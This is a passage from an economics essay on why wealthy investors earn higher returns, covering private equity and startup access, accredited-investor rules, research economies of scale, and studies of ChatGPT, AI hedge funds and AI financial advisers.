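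Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) found in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* that the profit of an American private firm falls by about three-quarters after its owner retires or dies early. Most of that profit apparently came from the owner's own skills, contacts and effort, which an outside investor can't buy.

Economists disagree about whether private companies return more to investors than listed ones. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, found that American private companies returned no more on average than listed shares, although their owners were much less diversified. They called this a puzzle because investors normally expect higher returns for taking extra risk. Owners might accept these returns because they like being their own boss, hope for a very large success, or overestimate their company's chances of survival.

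Kartashova (2014), in *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, applied the same method to later surveys and found that private companies did considerably better than listed ones between 1999 and 2007. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, extended the comparison and also found higher returns on private businesses from 2004 to 2022. The Federal Reserve paper on private and public businesses uses the same survey but found lower returns on private businesses for most of the past 30 years. The survey relies on owners' estimates of what their companies are worth, so different choices about valuation and owners' pay could change which group has the higher returns.

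In Sweden, Bach and colleagues found almost no return on private companies beyond a reward for risk, and the Sharpe ratio was between 0.22 and 0.26 for every wealth group. In the United States, by contrast, Balloch and Richers found that the Sharpe ratio was around 0.3 higher on private companies than on listed shares.

Some of that American advantage may come from infrequent valuations, which make private companies look safer than they are. Suppose a company's true value falls from $100 million to $80 million in one year, then rises to $110 million the next. If it were listed, its shares would fall 20% and then rise 38%. If the owner only updates the value at the end of the second year, the records show a steady gain of about 5% a year.

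The evidence shows that a few owners of private companies do extremely well and that many of them reach the top of the wealth distribution, but it doesn't establish that a typical private company is a better investment than a listed one. An AI adviser could suggest that an owner sell part of the company or keep other savings in an index fund. Following this advice would reduce the owner's risk, but it could have kept some of the richest founders from becoming so rich.

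### Barriers to investing in other people's companies

Private equity funds buy companies or stakes in them on behalf of investors, and venture capital funds do the same with young companies. An investor promises the fund a fixed amount, and the manager asks for it when there is a company to buy. The investor may have to wait 5 to 10 years or longer to get the money back.

In the United States, startups and private funds generally sell securities only to accredited investors, because selling to the wider public would require them to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. People qualify if they have a net worth above $1 million, not counting their main home, or if they earned more than $200,000 in each of the past two years. Married couples can combine their wealth or qualify with a joint income above $300,000. A company may raise money from up to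 35 people who don't qualify, but Gocmen and colleagues note that this low limit has generally kept such people from investing, except through crowdfunding.

For most people, passing the test depends on income or wealth, not knowledge. Someone who inherited $1.1 million last week passes, while a careful investor with a $150,000 salary and $600,000 in savings fails, even with an excellent AI adviser.

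An investor who qualifies for private funds still needs enough money to meet several minimum investments in order to diversify. If each fund requires $100,000, someone with $300,000 to invest can hold three. If each fund has 20% volatility from risks it doesn't share with the others, those risks would produce 11.5% volatility in a portfolio of three funds, but only 3.3% in a portfolio of 36. In 2019, clients in Balloch and Richers's data with less than $3 million held an average of 3.1 alternative investments, worth about $100,000 each. Those with more than $100 million held 35.8, worth about $6.1 million each.

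Sellers can also choose their investors. A promising startup often has more offers than it needs, so it can pick investors who bring customers, experienced staff or a famous name. Suppose an outsider offers $10,000 to each of 20 startups, of which ten will gain 20% and ten will lose 10%. If every startup takes the full amount, the investor earns 5%. But if the ten good ones take only $2,000 each and the ten bad ones take the full amount, the investor puts $20,000 into good companies and $100,000 into bad ones, and loses 5%. The investor judged the companies equally well in both cases, but could invest less in the good ones in the second.

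### What alternatives earn at different levels of wealth

The wealth managers' records show how much these barriers might matter. Wealthier clients earned about the same as others on cash, bonds and listed shares, but returns on alternatives rose steeply with wealth:

| Client's wealth | Average yearly return on alternatives, 2016–2022 |
|---|---|
| Under $3 million | 2.94% |
| $3 million to $10 million | 4.12% |
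| $10 million to $30 million | 5.43% |
| $30 million to $100 million | 6.38% |
| Over $100 million | 7.58% |

The gap of 4.6 percentage points is about ten times the gap in returns on whole portfolios. For a client with a quarter of their wealth in alternatives, earning the top group's return instead of the bottom group's would add almost 1.2 points to their overall return.

Clients with less than $3 million earned 2.94% on alternatives, while clients on average earned about 6.75% on listed shares. Balloch and Richers point out that a client of average wealth would have earned a lower return by copying the richest clients' mix of assets. The rich earned more because their alternatives performed better, not because they owned more of them.

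The researchers then looked for the cause of the gap and ruled out two explanations. The first was that the richest clients held obscure investments at inflated values. About half of all the investments appeared in commercial databases, which describe them independently, and the gap was large among these investments and small among the rest. The second explanation was that rich clients owned older funds that were closer to paying out.

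Fees explain part of the gap. Funds of funds, which invest in other funds and charge an extra layer of fees, earned 1.3 points a year less than other alternatives. Among clients who held the same investment on the same date, the richest group earned 0.81 points more than the poorest, possibly because investors who commit larger sums may be able to negotiate lower fees. Across different investments, the gap between these groups was 2.31 points, so differences in terms on the same investment might account for roughly a third of it. This estimate is fairly uncertain, and much of the difference disappeared after an adjustment for risk.

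Risk and diversification explain most of the rest. The average alternative investment of the richest clients had a volatility of 23.5%, compared with 14.4% for the least wealthy clients. Its return was higher, but not relative to its risk. The richest clients owned so many alternatives that, as a whole, these holdings were no more volatile than other clients' alternatives. Once Balloch and Richers accounted for the number of holdings of each type, wealth no longer had a statistically significant effect on risk-adjusted returns. Less wealthy clients who were well diversified also did better.

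Access to many funds therefore matters more than skill at choosing the best one. But the results cover only seven years and rely on valuations that fund managers partly control. Venture capital did especially well in this period, and only clients with more than $100 million earned significantly more from it than the smallest clients.

### Wealthy individuals and startups

Gocmen and colleagues used PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals, to study what wealthy Americans earned from startups. These investors put $0.4 billion into American startups in 2004 and $15 billion in 2022. Their share of the money startups raised grew from 2% to 6%. Most of the increase came from people who had not invested in startups before, and 82% of the investments were direct rather than through a fund.

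To estimate returns, the researchers compared each company's value just after one round of fundraising with its value just before the next. If the first was $10 million and the second was $15 million, existing shareholders gained 50%. This method leaves out the new investors' money, which makes the company larger but isn't a gain. Struggling startups rarely raise more money, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate their missing values, which are usually lower.

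By the end of 2022, the investments were worth $327 billion, almost twice what the same money would have been worth in any of three stock market indexes. Startups beat all three in 14 of the 19 years. But the typical investor earned close to nothing. Investors at the 20th percentile consistently lost money, while those at the 95th often more than doubled theirs in a single year. Someone who put $25,000 into one startup would be unlikely to earn the average return, because it depends on a few huge successes.

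Some of the average return was a reward for risk, since the investments had a beta of about 1.4. Gocmen and colleagues estimate that wealthy individuals had an alpha of 8.6% a month, or around 170% a year when compounded, which is too high to be a realistic measure of skill. The calculation gives the most weight to companies that received the most money over the whole period. These tended to be the ones that succeeded, and an investor in 2005 couldn't have known which they would be. Some individuals ranked high year after year, which is better evidence of skill, although access to better deals could produce the same pattern.

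Tax rules increased wealthy investors' advantage. Since 1993, investors who hold shares in certain small companies for at least five years have been able to exclude some of the gain from federal tax. Congress raised the excluded share from 50% to 75% in 2009 and to 100% in 2010, generally for up to $10 million of gains per company. With the full exclusion, someone with a $10 million gain that would otherwise be taxed at 24% saves $2.4 million. The change accounted for about 12% of the growth in wealthy individuals' startup investments. It also made eligible companies 5.2 percentage points more likely to remain active and private, which kept them closed to ordinary investors for longer.

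The study then estimates how much of the rise in wealth inequality came from startups beating the stock market. It recalculates each household's wealth as if the startup money had gone into the NASDAQ 100, an index with many technology companies. The difference accounts for 26% of the growth in the wealth share of the richest 0.5% between 2010 and 2022. That share grew by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the startup advantage explains around 0.4 points.

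The 26% also depends on a large correction for missing data. Tax filings for 2012 to 2022 show $152 billion of excluded gains, while PitchBook's deals imply only $28 billion, so the researchers multiplied all startup gains by about 5.4. Without this correction, the result is 5%. Founders and employees can claim the same tax exclusion, so some of the missing gains probably belong to them rather than to outside investors. In an earlier version of the paper, Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2025) put the share at 14%, even though they valued the investments at almost $490 billion. The effect's direction is plausible, but its size is still very uncertain.

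### A model of exclusive access

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist give private companies a much larger role. In their model, everyone can invest in listed companies, but only the richest 1% can invest in innovative private ones. They estimate that this exclusive access accounts for half to two-thirds of the rise in the top 1%'s wealth share since 1979.

They first estimated what patents are worth. When a listed company receives a patent, its share price tends to move, and the size of the move suggests the patent's value. The researchers used this relationship to estimate the value of private companies' patents from features such as how often later patents cite them. After subtracting the cost of research, they found that private companies created 16.5% of the value of American innovation in 1979 and 38.9% in 2015. Private companies' share of patents did not grow, but their patents became relatively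 more valuable.

The model then gives all of this private value to the top 1%:

Extra return of the top 1% = after-tax value of private innovation, as a share of all wealth ÷ top 1%'s share of all wealth

In recent decades, private innovation has added about 1% a year, after tax, to total American wealth. If the top 1% own 32% of wealth and receive all of that gain, their annual return is about 3.1 percentage points higher than everyone else's (1 ÷ 0.32).

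The top 1%'s share of wealth actually rose from 23.2% in 1979 to 35.8% in 2015. The table shows how much of that increase the model produces under different assumptions about who can invest:

| Who can invest in innovative private companies | Rise in the top 1%'s wealth share, in points |
|---|---|
| No one has special access | 1.0 |
| Only the top 1% | 8.8 |
| Top 1%, with half access for the next 4% | 7.0 |
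| The same, plus quarter access for the next 5% | 6.4 |
| Anyone with over $1 million, adjusted for inflation since 1979 | 7.1 |
| Anyone with over $1 million, not adjusted for inflation | 4.3 |
| Actual rise | 12.6 |

The assumption that only the top 1% can invest is too strict. No American data show exactly who owns innovative private companies, but the top 1% hold about 65% of all private-business wealth. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist argue that their share is higher for innovative companies, because many businesses owned by less wealthy people are ordinary ones such as plumbing firms. Giving the rest of the top 10% partial access lowers the model's result to about half of the actual rise.

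The last version in the table is closest to the law, since the accredited-investor threshold of $1 million doesn't rise with inflation. This version accounts for only about a third of the actual increase. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist conclude that the legal threshold is not the main barrier, and that something else must limit access to only people near the very top. They may be right, because investment minimums and sellers' preferences could easily exclude someone with $1.5 million. But the weak result could also mean that access matters less than the main version of the model suggests.

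The model also assumes that people get access to private deals by being rich, but many people become rich by founding a company. A founder whose shares are worth $50 million is in the top 1% because of those shares, and letting more people invest in startups would not have made this founder much poorer. In the Norwegian data, the wealthiest people who started with little earned more than those who started rich, which suggests that founding a company matters as much as being allowed to invest in one.

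The model also gives ordinary workers no share of the gains that pension funds make in private markets, although those gains help pay for their retirements. Wealthy individuals provided only about 6% of the money that American startups raised in 2022, and institutions provided most of the rest. Some of these institutions invest for very rich people, but others are pension funds. Pension funds keep only a small part of their money in private markets, so counting those gains would reduce the estimate but not overturn it.

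Exclusive access probably increased inequality, but "half to two-thirds" is better read as the result if nearly all the gains from private innovation went to people who were already rich.

### What ordinary investors can buy in late 2026

American policy has been moving towards wider access. In August 2025, the president signed an executive order directing the Department of Labor to make it easier for 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that employers offer, to include private assets. Workers don't have to be accredited investors if the plan invests through a professionally managed fund. But the employer still decides which funds to offer, and workers can sue if it chooses carelessly.

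The effect on most workers' returns would be small. If a retirement fund put 10% of its money into private companies and they beat listed shares by 1 percentage point after fees, the worker's overall return would rise by 0.1 percentage points. That is $100 a year on savings of $100,000.

Some funds also sell private assets directly to individuals, with lower minimums than traditional private equity funds. They usually allow some withdrawals, but many limit the total to around 5% of the fund each quarter. If investors who own 20% of such a fund all want to leave, they can take out only about a quarter of their money at first.

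Fees could use up much of the benefit. Funds of funds lagged other alternatives by 1.3 points a year. Over 40 years, a difference that size would reduce the final value of $100 from about $1,497 at a 7% return to $918 at 5.7%. The widely sold "alternative funds" from large managers such as BlackRock and AQR earned less than 5% a year on average for clients at every level of wealth. These funds mostly hold traded securities, so newer funds that own private companies could do better. Still, Balloch and Richers conclude that wider access is unlikely to earn most ordinary investors more than listed shares would, unless it also removes obstacles such as high minimums.

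Ordinary investors can now buy shares in several leading AI companies without special access. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which had bought the AI company xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on November 19, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Microsoft shareholders also indirectly own part of OpenAI, since Microsoft held about 27% of it after a reorganization in October 2025.

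Anthropic's IPO shows how much the terms of access can matter. The company sold shares at $83, but they opened on the stock exchange at $111.50 and traded at around $95 by mid-afternoon. An investor who received shares in the offering was then up 14%, while one who bought at the opening price was down 15%. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Some of them therefore got the lower price, but there were not enough shares for everyone who wanted them.

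The largest gains came before the listing. Private investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and at the offer price it was worth more than $1.4 trillion. The value of each share rose by a smaller multiple because the company had issued many new shares in between, but early investors' gains were still very large. International Business Times' *Anthropic's $81 Billion IPO Could Make Early Investors Billions* (2026) contrasts these gains with the risks for people who buy after the listing. Anthropic's success is clear only in hindsight, and many other startups from the same years did not succeed.

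Even while Anthropic was private, index fund investors owned a small part of it through Amazon and Alphabet, which had both invested in it. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) explains that index funds can also buy Anthropic's own shares over time. Human advisers were already considering how their clients should approach the stock before it was listed, according to *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026). A cautious AI adviser might recommend that a client with a broad index fund do nothing, because the fund will probably buy the shares anyway.

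### What AI diligence could change

Before investing in a private company or fund, a careful investor checks its accounts, contracts, fees and competitors. This work is called due diligence. An AI adviser could do much of it cheaply, which would matter most to people making small investments. It could find a second layer of fees, explain when investors can withdraw, or warn that three venture capital funds all own the same companies.

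The most useful advice would often be to stay out of private deals. Suppose a client with $2 million has 10% of it in alternatives that earn 2.94%. Moving that money to listed shares that earn 6.75% would add almost 0.4 percentage points to the client's overall return, though it could also add risk. Better diligence would help less with the best startups. In the earlier example with 20 startups, an AI that correctly identified the ten good ones could help the investor avoid the ten bad ones and earn $4,000 instead of losing $6,000. But the good startups would still accept only $20,000 of the $100,000 the investor offered them.

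An adviser also can't make a client accredited or persuade a fund to accept $500 when its minimum is $100,000. A new fund could pool the savings of thousands of small investors to meet the minimum. But it would have to compete for good deals with investors who can offer a startup more than money. Companies that can raise enough money privately may have little reason to go public, and this could become more common after full automation.

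Wider access would probably make private deals more expensive too. Gocmen and colleagues found that when the tax exclusion drew new investors into startups, existing investors' stakes became more valuable. Suppose a stake will be worth $1.5 million in five years. An investor who pays $750,000 for it earns about 15% a year. If millions of people with good AI advisers also want such stakes and the price rises to $1 million, a new investor earns about 8% a year. Anyone who already owns the stake gains $250,000 immediately.

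## Information and economies of scale in research

Checking a private fund's accounts takes about as much work for a $50,000 stake as for a $5 million one. The same is true of research into listed shares, so large investors can spread its cost over more money. AI could remove this advantage by making research almost free. But a tip about an underpriced share is worth nothing once everyone has acted on it, whereas advice about fees or loans saves a client just as much if everyone else follows it too.

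### Why research pays more on a large fortune

Suppose a research service raises an investor's return by 0.5 percentage points a year and costs $10,000. It pays for itself only above $2 million of wealth, since 0.5% of $2 million is $10,000. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the service pays above $20,000. The table shows the gain after costs, in percentage points a year, for investors who buy the research only when it pays:

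| Wealth | Research costs $10,000 | Research costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $200,000 | 0 | 0.45 |
| $2 million | 0 | 0.495 |
| $20 million | 0.45 | 0.4995 |

The investor with $20 million earns 0.45 percentage points more than the one with $200,000 when research is expensive, but only about 0.05 points more when it is cheap. Research into shares helps only with the money held in shares, so someone who keeps a fifth of their savings in shares would need about $100,000 of savings before the $100 service paid for itself.

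Arrow built a model on this idea. Investors in the model bet on an uncertain outcome and can buy more precise forecasts of it. Precision costs the same per unit however much they buy, much as each extra interview adds the same amount to the cost of an opinion poll. The investor's final wealth is proportional to:

(initial wealth − spending on research) × √precision

An investor who starts with no information does best by spending a third of their wealth on research. An investor with $90,000 spends $30,000 and bets the other $60,000. An investor with $9 million spends $3 million. That buys 100 times the precision, so the wealthier investor gets back ten times as much per dollar of initial wealth. If neither could buy research, both would expect the same return.

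Arrow did not find this prediction credible, since nobody with 100 times as much to invest earns ten times the return. Research also takes time, which may be worth more to richer people, and some uncertainty will remain however much an investor spends. But it is still plausible that returns rise with wealth. Cheaper research would not close the gap in this model, because richer investors would still buy more of it.

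In *Wealth, Information Acquisition, and Portfolio Choice*, Peress (2004) applied the argument to shares. Research makes investors more certain about what shares will return, so they are willing to own more of them, which makes further research more valuable. Rich people therefore put a larger fraction of their wealth into risky assets, even if they dislike losing 10% of their wealth as much as anyone else does. In *Erratum*, Peress (2011) corrected a mistake in the model by having investors learn about the average payoff of shares instead of the payoff in a particular period, but the conclusions did not change.

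If this theory is right, people who do more research should earn more for the risk they take. Guiso and Jappelli (2018), in *Investment in Financial Information and Portfolio Performance*, tested this with a 2004 survey of 1,834 customers of the Italian bank UniCredit. Wealthier customers spent more time gathering financial information. Customers who spent two to four hours a week on it had average returns 0.22 percentage points higher than those who spent none, but their Sharpe ratios were 27% lower. On a €50,000 portfolio, the extra return would be €110 a year for 100 to 200 hours of work, with considerably more risk.

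Guiso and Jappelli attribute this to overconfidence. Investors who overestimate what they have learned take risks that don't pay, and the customers who gathered more information were also less diversified. An AI adviser could save them hours of reading, but it could also make them overconfident.

### When everyone has the same research

Arrow's investors bet at fixed odds, but in a stock market the odds change as people act on what they know. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a close reading of the company's accounts shows the share is worth $105. The first investor to read them can buy at $100 and gain 5%. If everyone reads them at the same moment, nobody will sell for less than $105, and only people who already owned shares will gain.

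In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices cannot reflect everything that research could reveal. If they did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough that the profit from finding errors covers the cost of the research. When research becomes cheaper, more people do it and the remaining errors get smaller.

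In the earlier example, suppose that once the research costs $100, so many people use it that its value falls from 0.5 percentage points a year to 0.05. It is then worth buying only for investors with more than $200,000. The investor with $20 million gains just under 0.05 points, down from 0.45, and the investor with $20,000 still gains nothing.

The economist William Sharpe showed in 1991 why research can't raise the average investor's return from trading shares. Suppose the market returns 6%. Index funds own the same fraction of every company, so they earn 6% before costs. Active investors, who choose their own shares, together own the remaining fraction, which is also the same for every company, so as a group they earn 6% before costs too. If half of their money earns 7%, the other half must earn 5%. If an AI gives all of them the same research, they all earn 6%, minus the cost of the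 AI.

In this example, the active investors who used to lose now earn a point more, the winners earn a point less, and index investors earn the same as before. The losers could have gained that point without any research by buying an index fund. Better research could still raise the average return if it steered money towards more productive companies, but index investors would share in that gain too.

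Research is most valuable when few others have it. *Information Acquisition and Portfolio Under-Diversification* notes that assets have low expected returns when many investors learn about them, so investors do better to specialize in different assets. If an adviser recommended the same undervalued share to ten million clients, their buying would soon make it expensive.

Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, reach a similar result for trading programs that learn by trial and error from market prices. Even if the programs start out differently, they converge on the same strategy, and as more of them use it, each one's profit falls to zero. The most sophisticated human traders always do better than the programs, because they have private information that prices reveal only imperfectly. The programs beat the least sophisticated humans only when prices contain little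 noise and the humans' own information is neither very good nor very poor. These results assume that the programs have no private information, so a fund that gave its AI data nobody else had could keep an advantage.

### Models in which better technology favors the rich

*Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2015) argues that progress in information technology can widen the gap in returns even if it improves everyone's research. In the paper's model, sophisticated investors can process more information than others, but everyone's capacity is limited. Each extra bit of capacity halves an investor's typical forecasting error.

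Suppose a novice has one bit of capacity and a professional has two. Their errors are a half and a quarter of what they would be without research. If new technology doubles both capacities, the errors fall to a quarter and a sixteenth. Both forecast better than before, but the novice's error is now four times the professional's, up from twice. Professionals then buy more of the shares that are about to do well, pushing up those shares' prices, and novices move into safer assets.

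Kacperczyk and colleagues fitted the model to American data from 1989 to 2012. In the model, sophisticated investors earned 2.8 percentage points a year more than others, compared with about 3 points in the data. *Investor sophistication and capital income inequality* (2019), the published version, also concludes that inequality grows as information technology improves.

The result assumes that some investors start with more capacity and that progress doesn't help the others catch up. The researchers set the size of the initial gap by comparing the financial wealth of the richest tenth of investors with that of the poorest half. An AI adviser that let a novice analyze a company almost as well as a professional would reduce the gap in capacity, and the model would then predict the opposite result.

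In *Who Benefits from Financial Innovation?*, Mihet (2020) separates the cost of owning shares from the cost of research. Investors in this model can stay out of the stock market, pay a fixed cost to own shares without doing research, or pay more to find a skilled fund that does the research for them. When owning shares becomes cheaper, more small investors enter the market and inequality falls. When research becomes cheaper, skilled funds attract more money and bid up share prices. Investors without research then earn a smaller premium, and those with the least money leave the market.

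Lowering the two costs can have opposite effects on how much savings an investor needs before owning shares is worthwhile. For the investor with a risk aversion of 3, who pays $100 a year to own shares, that threshold was about $10,000. If informed buyers push the equity premium from 5 points down to 4, the threshold rises to $15,000. If an AI adviser also cuts the cost of owning shares to $10 a year, it falls to $1,500.

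Mihet (2021) points out in *Financial Technology and the Inequality Gap* that small investors can avoid the high fixed cost of data by buying into a fund. But in the 2020 model, finding a skilled fund also has a fixed cost, so only people with enough money find the search worthwhile. The model's result depends on this assumption. In a later version of the 2021 paper, Mihet (2025) concludes that subsidizing research alone can increase inequality, while making it easier to own shares reduces it. An AI adviser could make both research and share ownership cheaper, so its effect on inequality depends on which cost falls more.

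In *The Participation Reversal Puzzle*, Mainardi, Mihet and Veldkamp (2026) use this distinction to explain why ownership of risky assets among Americans rose in the 1990s and fell after the mid-2000s, even though financial technology kept getting cheaper. In surveys and wealth managers' records, they found that middle-wealth households left the market while informed investors earned higher returns and held riskier portfolios. They estimate that technology explains 49% of the fall in ownership after 2007. That estimate depends on their model being right about why people left, and the 2008 crash and the job losses that followed are obvious alternative reasons.

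Lei (2019), in *Information and Inequality*, also finds that cheaper information increases inequality, but for a different reason. In the model, everyone starts with the same wealth and invests in their own private project, so one person's research doesn't affect the price others pay. People who are lucky early on can afford more research into their project, which encourages them to put more money into it.

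Lei uses hedge fund fees to estimate that the cost of information fell by a factor of 11 for the median American household between 1981 and 2014. In the model, this fall raises the top 1%'s share of wealth from 24.4% to 32.7%, about two-thirds of the actual rise to 37.2%. The model's assumption of private projects fits family firms much better than listed shares, but hedge fund fees are a poor guide to the cost of researching a family firm.

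Schulz (2021), in *Redistribution of Return Inequality*, measured how strongly returns rise with size among private foundations in the United States. Foundations with ten times the endowment had lifetime returns about 26% higher, whereas in Arrow's model an investor with ten times the wealth would get back more than three times as much per dollar. Schulz also tested whether foundations earned less when others grew, as they should if better-informed investors take returns away from everyone else. They did, but the effect was very small. However, foundations own so little of the stock market that they may not affect one another much.

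### What small investors do when ChatGPT is down

Companies discuss their results with investors every quarter in calls whose transcripts average about 7,000 words. Professional investors used AI to analyze these calls long before most people could. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study in which Chang, Dong, Martin and Zhou used ChatGPT to rate how positive 19 years of calls were, then checked whether investors traded accordingly. Short sellers, who are mostly professionals betting that prices will fall, already traded in line with these ratings before ChatGPT came out. Small investors began to do so almost immediately after its release in November 2022, and nearly stopped during outages. ChatGPT therefore seems to have given them information that professionals already had. The comparison does not cover how much they earned.

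Outages are useful for research because they cut off access to ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to the stock market, such as software bugs. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours and lasted 101 minutes on average. For each of 2,340 stocks, the study compares trading during an outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. It identifies small investors' trades by prices that include fractions of a cent, which are typical when brokers fill such orders.

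| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of small investors' trades | −6.3% |
| Effect of a trade on the share price | −15% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices (effective spread) | −4.4% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Share prices also moved together less during outages, when a single common factor explained 11.4% of price movements across the market, compared with 17% at normal times. Signs of disagreement about individual shares increased. The study concludes that ChatGPT makes small investors' beliefs more alike, so their mistakes no longer cancel out. If 1,000 people each misjudge a different share, prices barely change, but if they all misjudge the same one, they can move its price.

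The study also finds signs that ChatGPT users overreact when they sell. When ChatGPT was working, prices fell further in the minutes after heavy selling by small investors, then recovered over the next three to five days. This pattern weakened during ChatGPT outages. Heavy buying, by contrast, preceded gains that lasted at least five days. Most of the differences between outages and normal times in these tests are only weakly significant.

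The fall in market-wide volatility seems too large for ChatGPT alone to explain, since small investors' trading fell by only about 6%. There were only 21 outages, so a few unusually calm afternoons could have a large effect on the results. The study also has no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT or of any individual's trades. Models are now much more capable and there are more to choose from, so the effects could be different today.

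Other studies are more favorable to ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues (2025), whose work is described in a review by He, also used outages and found that ChatGPT helped small investors trade on better information. Ecker and colleagues (2026) found the same in a large set of questions people had asked an AI. Even-Tov and colleagues (2025) found that during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, but their risk-adjusted returns did not change. ChatGPT had apparently helped Italians diversify but not pick better shares.

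### Hedge funds that use AI

Hedge funds have more to gain from AI research because they invest far larger sums. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated which hedge funds were using generative AI from their trades. They first predicted each fund's quarterly trades from ordinary financial data, then measured how much the predictions improved when they added ChatGPT's reading of companies' conference calls. By this measure, 21% of hedge funds had started using generative AI in 2022, more than 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024.

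The researchers then compared funds' returns before and after ChatGPT's release. Relying on AI at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th was associated with an extra 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points of return a year after adjusting for risk, depending on the method of adjustment. Large, older and more active hedge funds made these gains, especially if they employed AI specialists. Small and young hedge funds and other kinds of investment companies made no significant gains.

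This supports Kacperczyk and colleagues' argument, since all of these investors could use ChatGPT but only those with more resources profited. A fund with good human analysts might reach the same conclusions as ChatGPT and so look like a heavy user. But Sheng and colleagues also surveyed fund managers, and the managers' answers broadly matched the measure of ChatGPT use. Larger funds and those with better past returns adopted AI first, so some of the gain may come from other advantages.

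Older forms of AI have a longer record. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, NBER, 2026) examines 7,896 American hedge funds from 2005 to 2024. It counts a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description mentions specific AI techniques for predicting prices and generating trades. Before 2017, these funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or roughly 6 points a year. Since then, the difference has been statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for funds that adopted AI early.

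AI was probably the source of the advantage, because AI-driven funds also beat other funds run by the same firm by about 0.35 percentage points a month. Crowding into the same trades probably did not cause the decline, because the AI-driven funds' returns had an average correlation of only 0.02 with one another, compared with 0.12 among other funds with similar strategies. Competition from other investors may have removed the opportunities instead.

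The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues studied AI-driven funds that mostly trade on broad economic trends, while Sheng and colleagues studied funds that used generative AI to help choose shares soon after ChatGPT's release. If generative AI follows the same course as earlier methods, the advantage of funds that use it will shrink as rivals catch up.

Even while the advantage lasts, it adds little to most fortunes. A typical hedge fund required at least $1.26 million from a new investor in 2013, according to Lei, so few households could invest in one. If a household held 10% of its wealth in a fund that earned 1.8 to 3.5 extra percentage points, its overall return would rise by about 0.2 to 0.35 points before the fund's fees.

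### How much of the gap came from information

If better research explained much of the gap, wealthy households' listed shares should earn more than their risks predict. The Swedish tests for skill, the Norwegian tax records and the American wealth managers' data show little sign of this.

These results conflict with Kacperczyk and colleagues' explanation of the 3-point gap. In their model, sophisticated investors earn more mainly by moving into shares that are about to do well, which should produce alpha. The 3-point gap is a raw difference, so it could equally come from owning riskier assets.

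These tests could still miss a small advantage. Suppose research earns a household in the top 1% an extra 0.5 percentage points a year on its listed shares, which make up a third of its wealth. That would add about 0.17 points to its overall return. In Norway and Sweden, the gap in returns between the median and the top 1% is about 2 points, so this advantage would explain less than a tenth of it.

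Information could also raise returns without producing alpha. In Peress's model, research makes rich investors more willing to own shares, so part of their apparent reward for risk comes from knowing more. But two findings don't fit the model well. The Italian customers who gathered the most information had worse Sharpe ratios, and Swedish lottery winners put a smaller share of their savings into risky assets after becoming richer.

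The case for an information advantage is stronger for private companies, which have no public price reflecting what better-informed investors know. In the stock market, a small investor can benefit from other people's research by buying an index fund, because professionals have already spent billions of dollars trying to price the stocks correctly.

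## What AI advisers recommend, and to whom

Since an index fund gives small investors the benefit of other people's research, a good AI adviser should usually recommend one. Whether current models do so depends on the question. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan asked several models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, for shares that would beat a market index over the next year. The models recommended only a few, mainly in large companies with recent share price gains and a lot of media attention. Carlin and colleagues found no statistically significant return beyond what the portfolios' risks would predict.

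People who ask a broader question about their savings get more sensible advice. In the survey and simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recommended diversified funds to nearly everyone.

### A lifetime of advice from GPT-5.2

Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults and kept 952 responses. Each person wrote three prompts for an AI adviser: a description of their finances, a question about how much to spend in the coming year, and a question about how to invest. Most prompts were short and vague. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. In a typical example from MIT Sloan, someone asks where to invest $50 and then another $25 a month.

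The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22. Each year, they gave every simulated person the prompts of a survey respondent with a similar age, income and job status, changing the numbers to match the simulated person's finances. GPT-5.2 replied in up to 200 words, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the reply into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's pay, job losses and market returns at random, using patterns from American data.

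In one case, a 26-year-old had $62,223 of income after tax and $24,380 in savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund worth three to six months of essential expenses and regular investments in cheap index funds. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for share funds and $5,400 for bonds and other safe assets.

The table compares what respondents do now with what would happen if they followed the advice exactly:

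| | Now | After one round of advice | After following advice every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own any shares | About 67% | 5 to 10 points more | Nearly everyone |
| Average share of savings in shares | About 30% | About 5 points more | About 65% |
| Have less than $10,000 saved | Over 20% in every age group | Fewer in every age group | Almost no one after age 30 |

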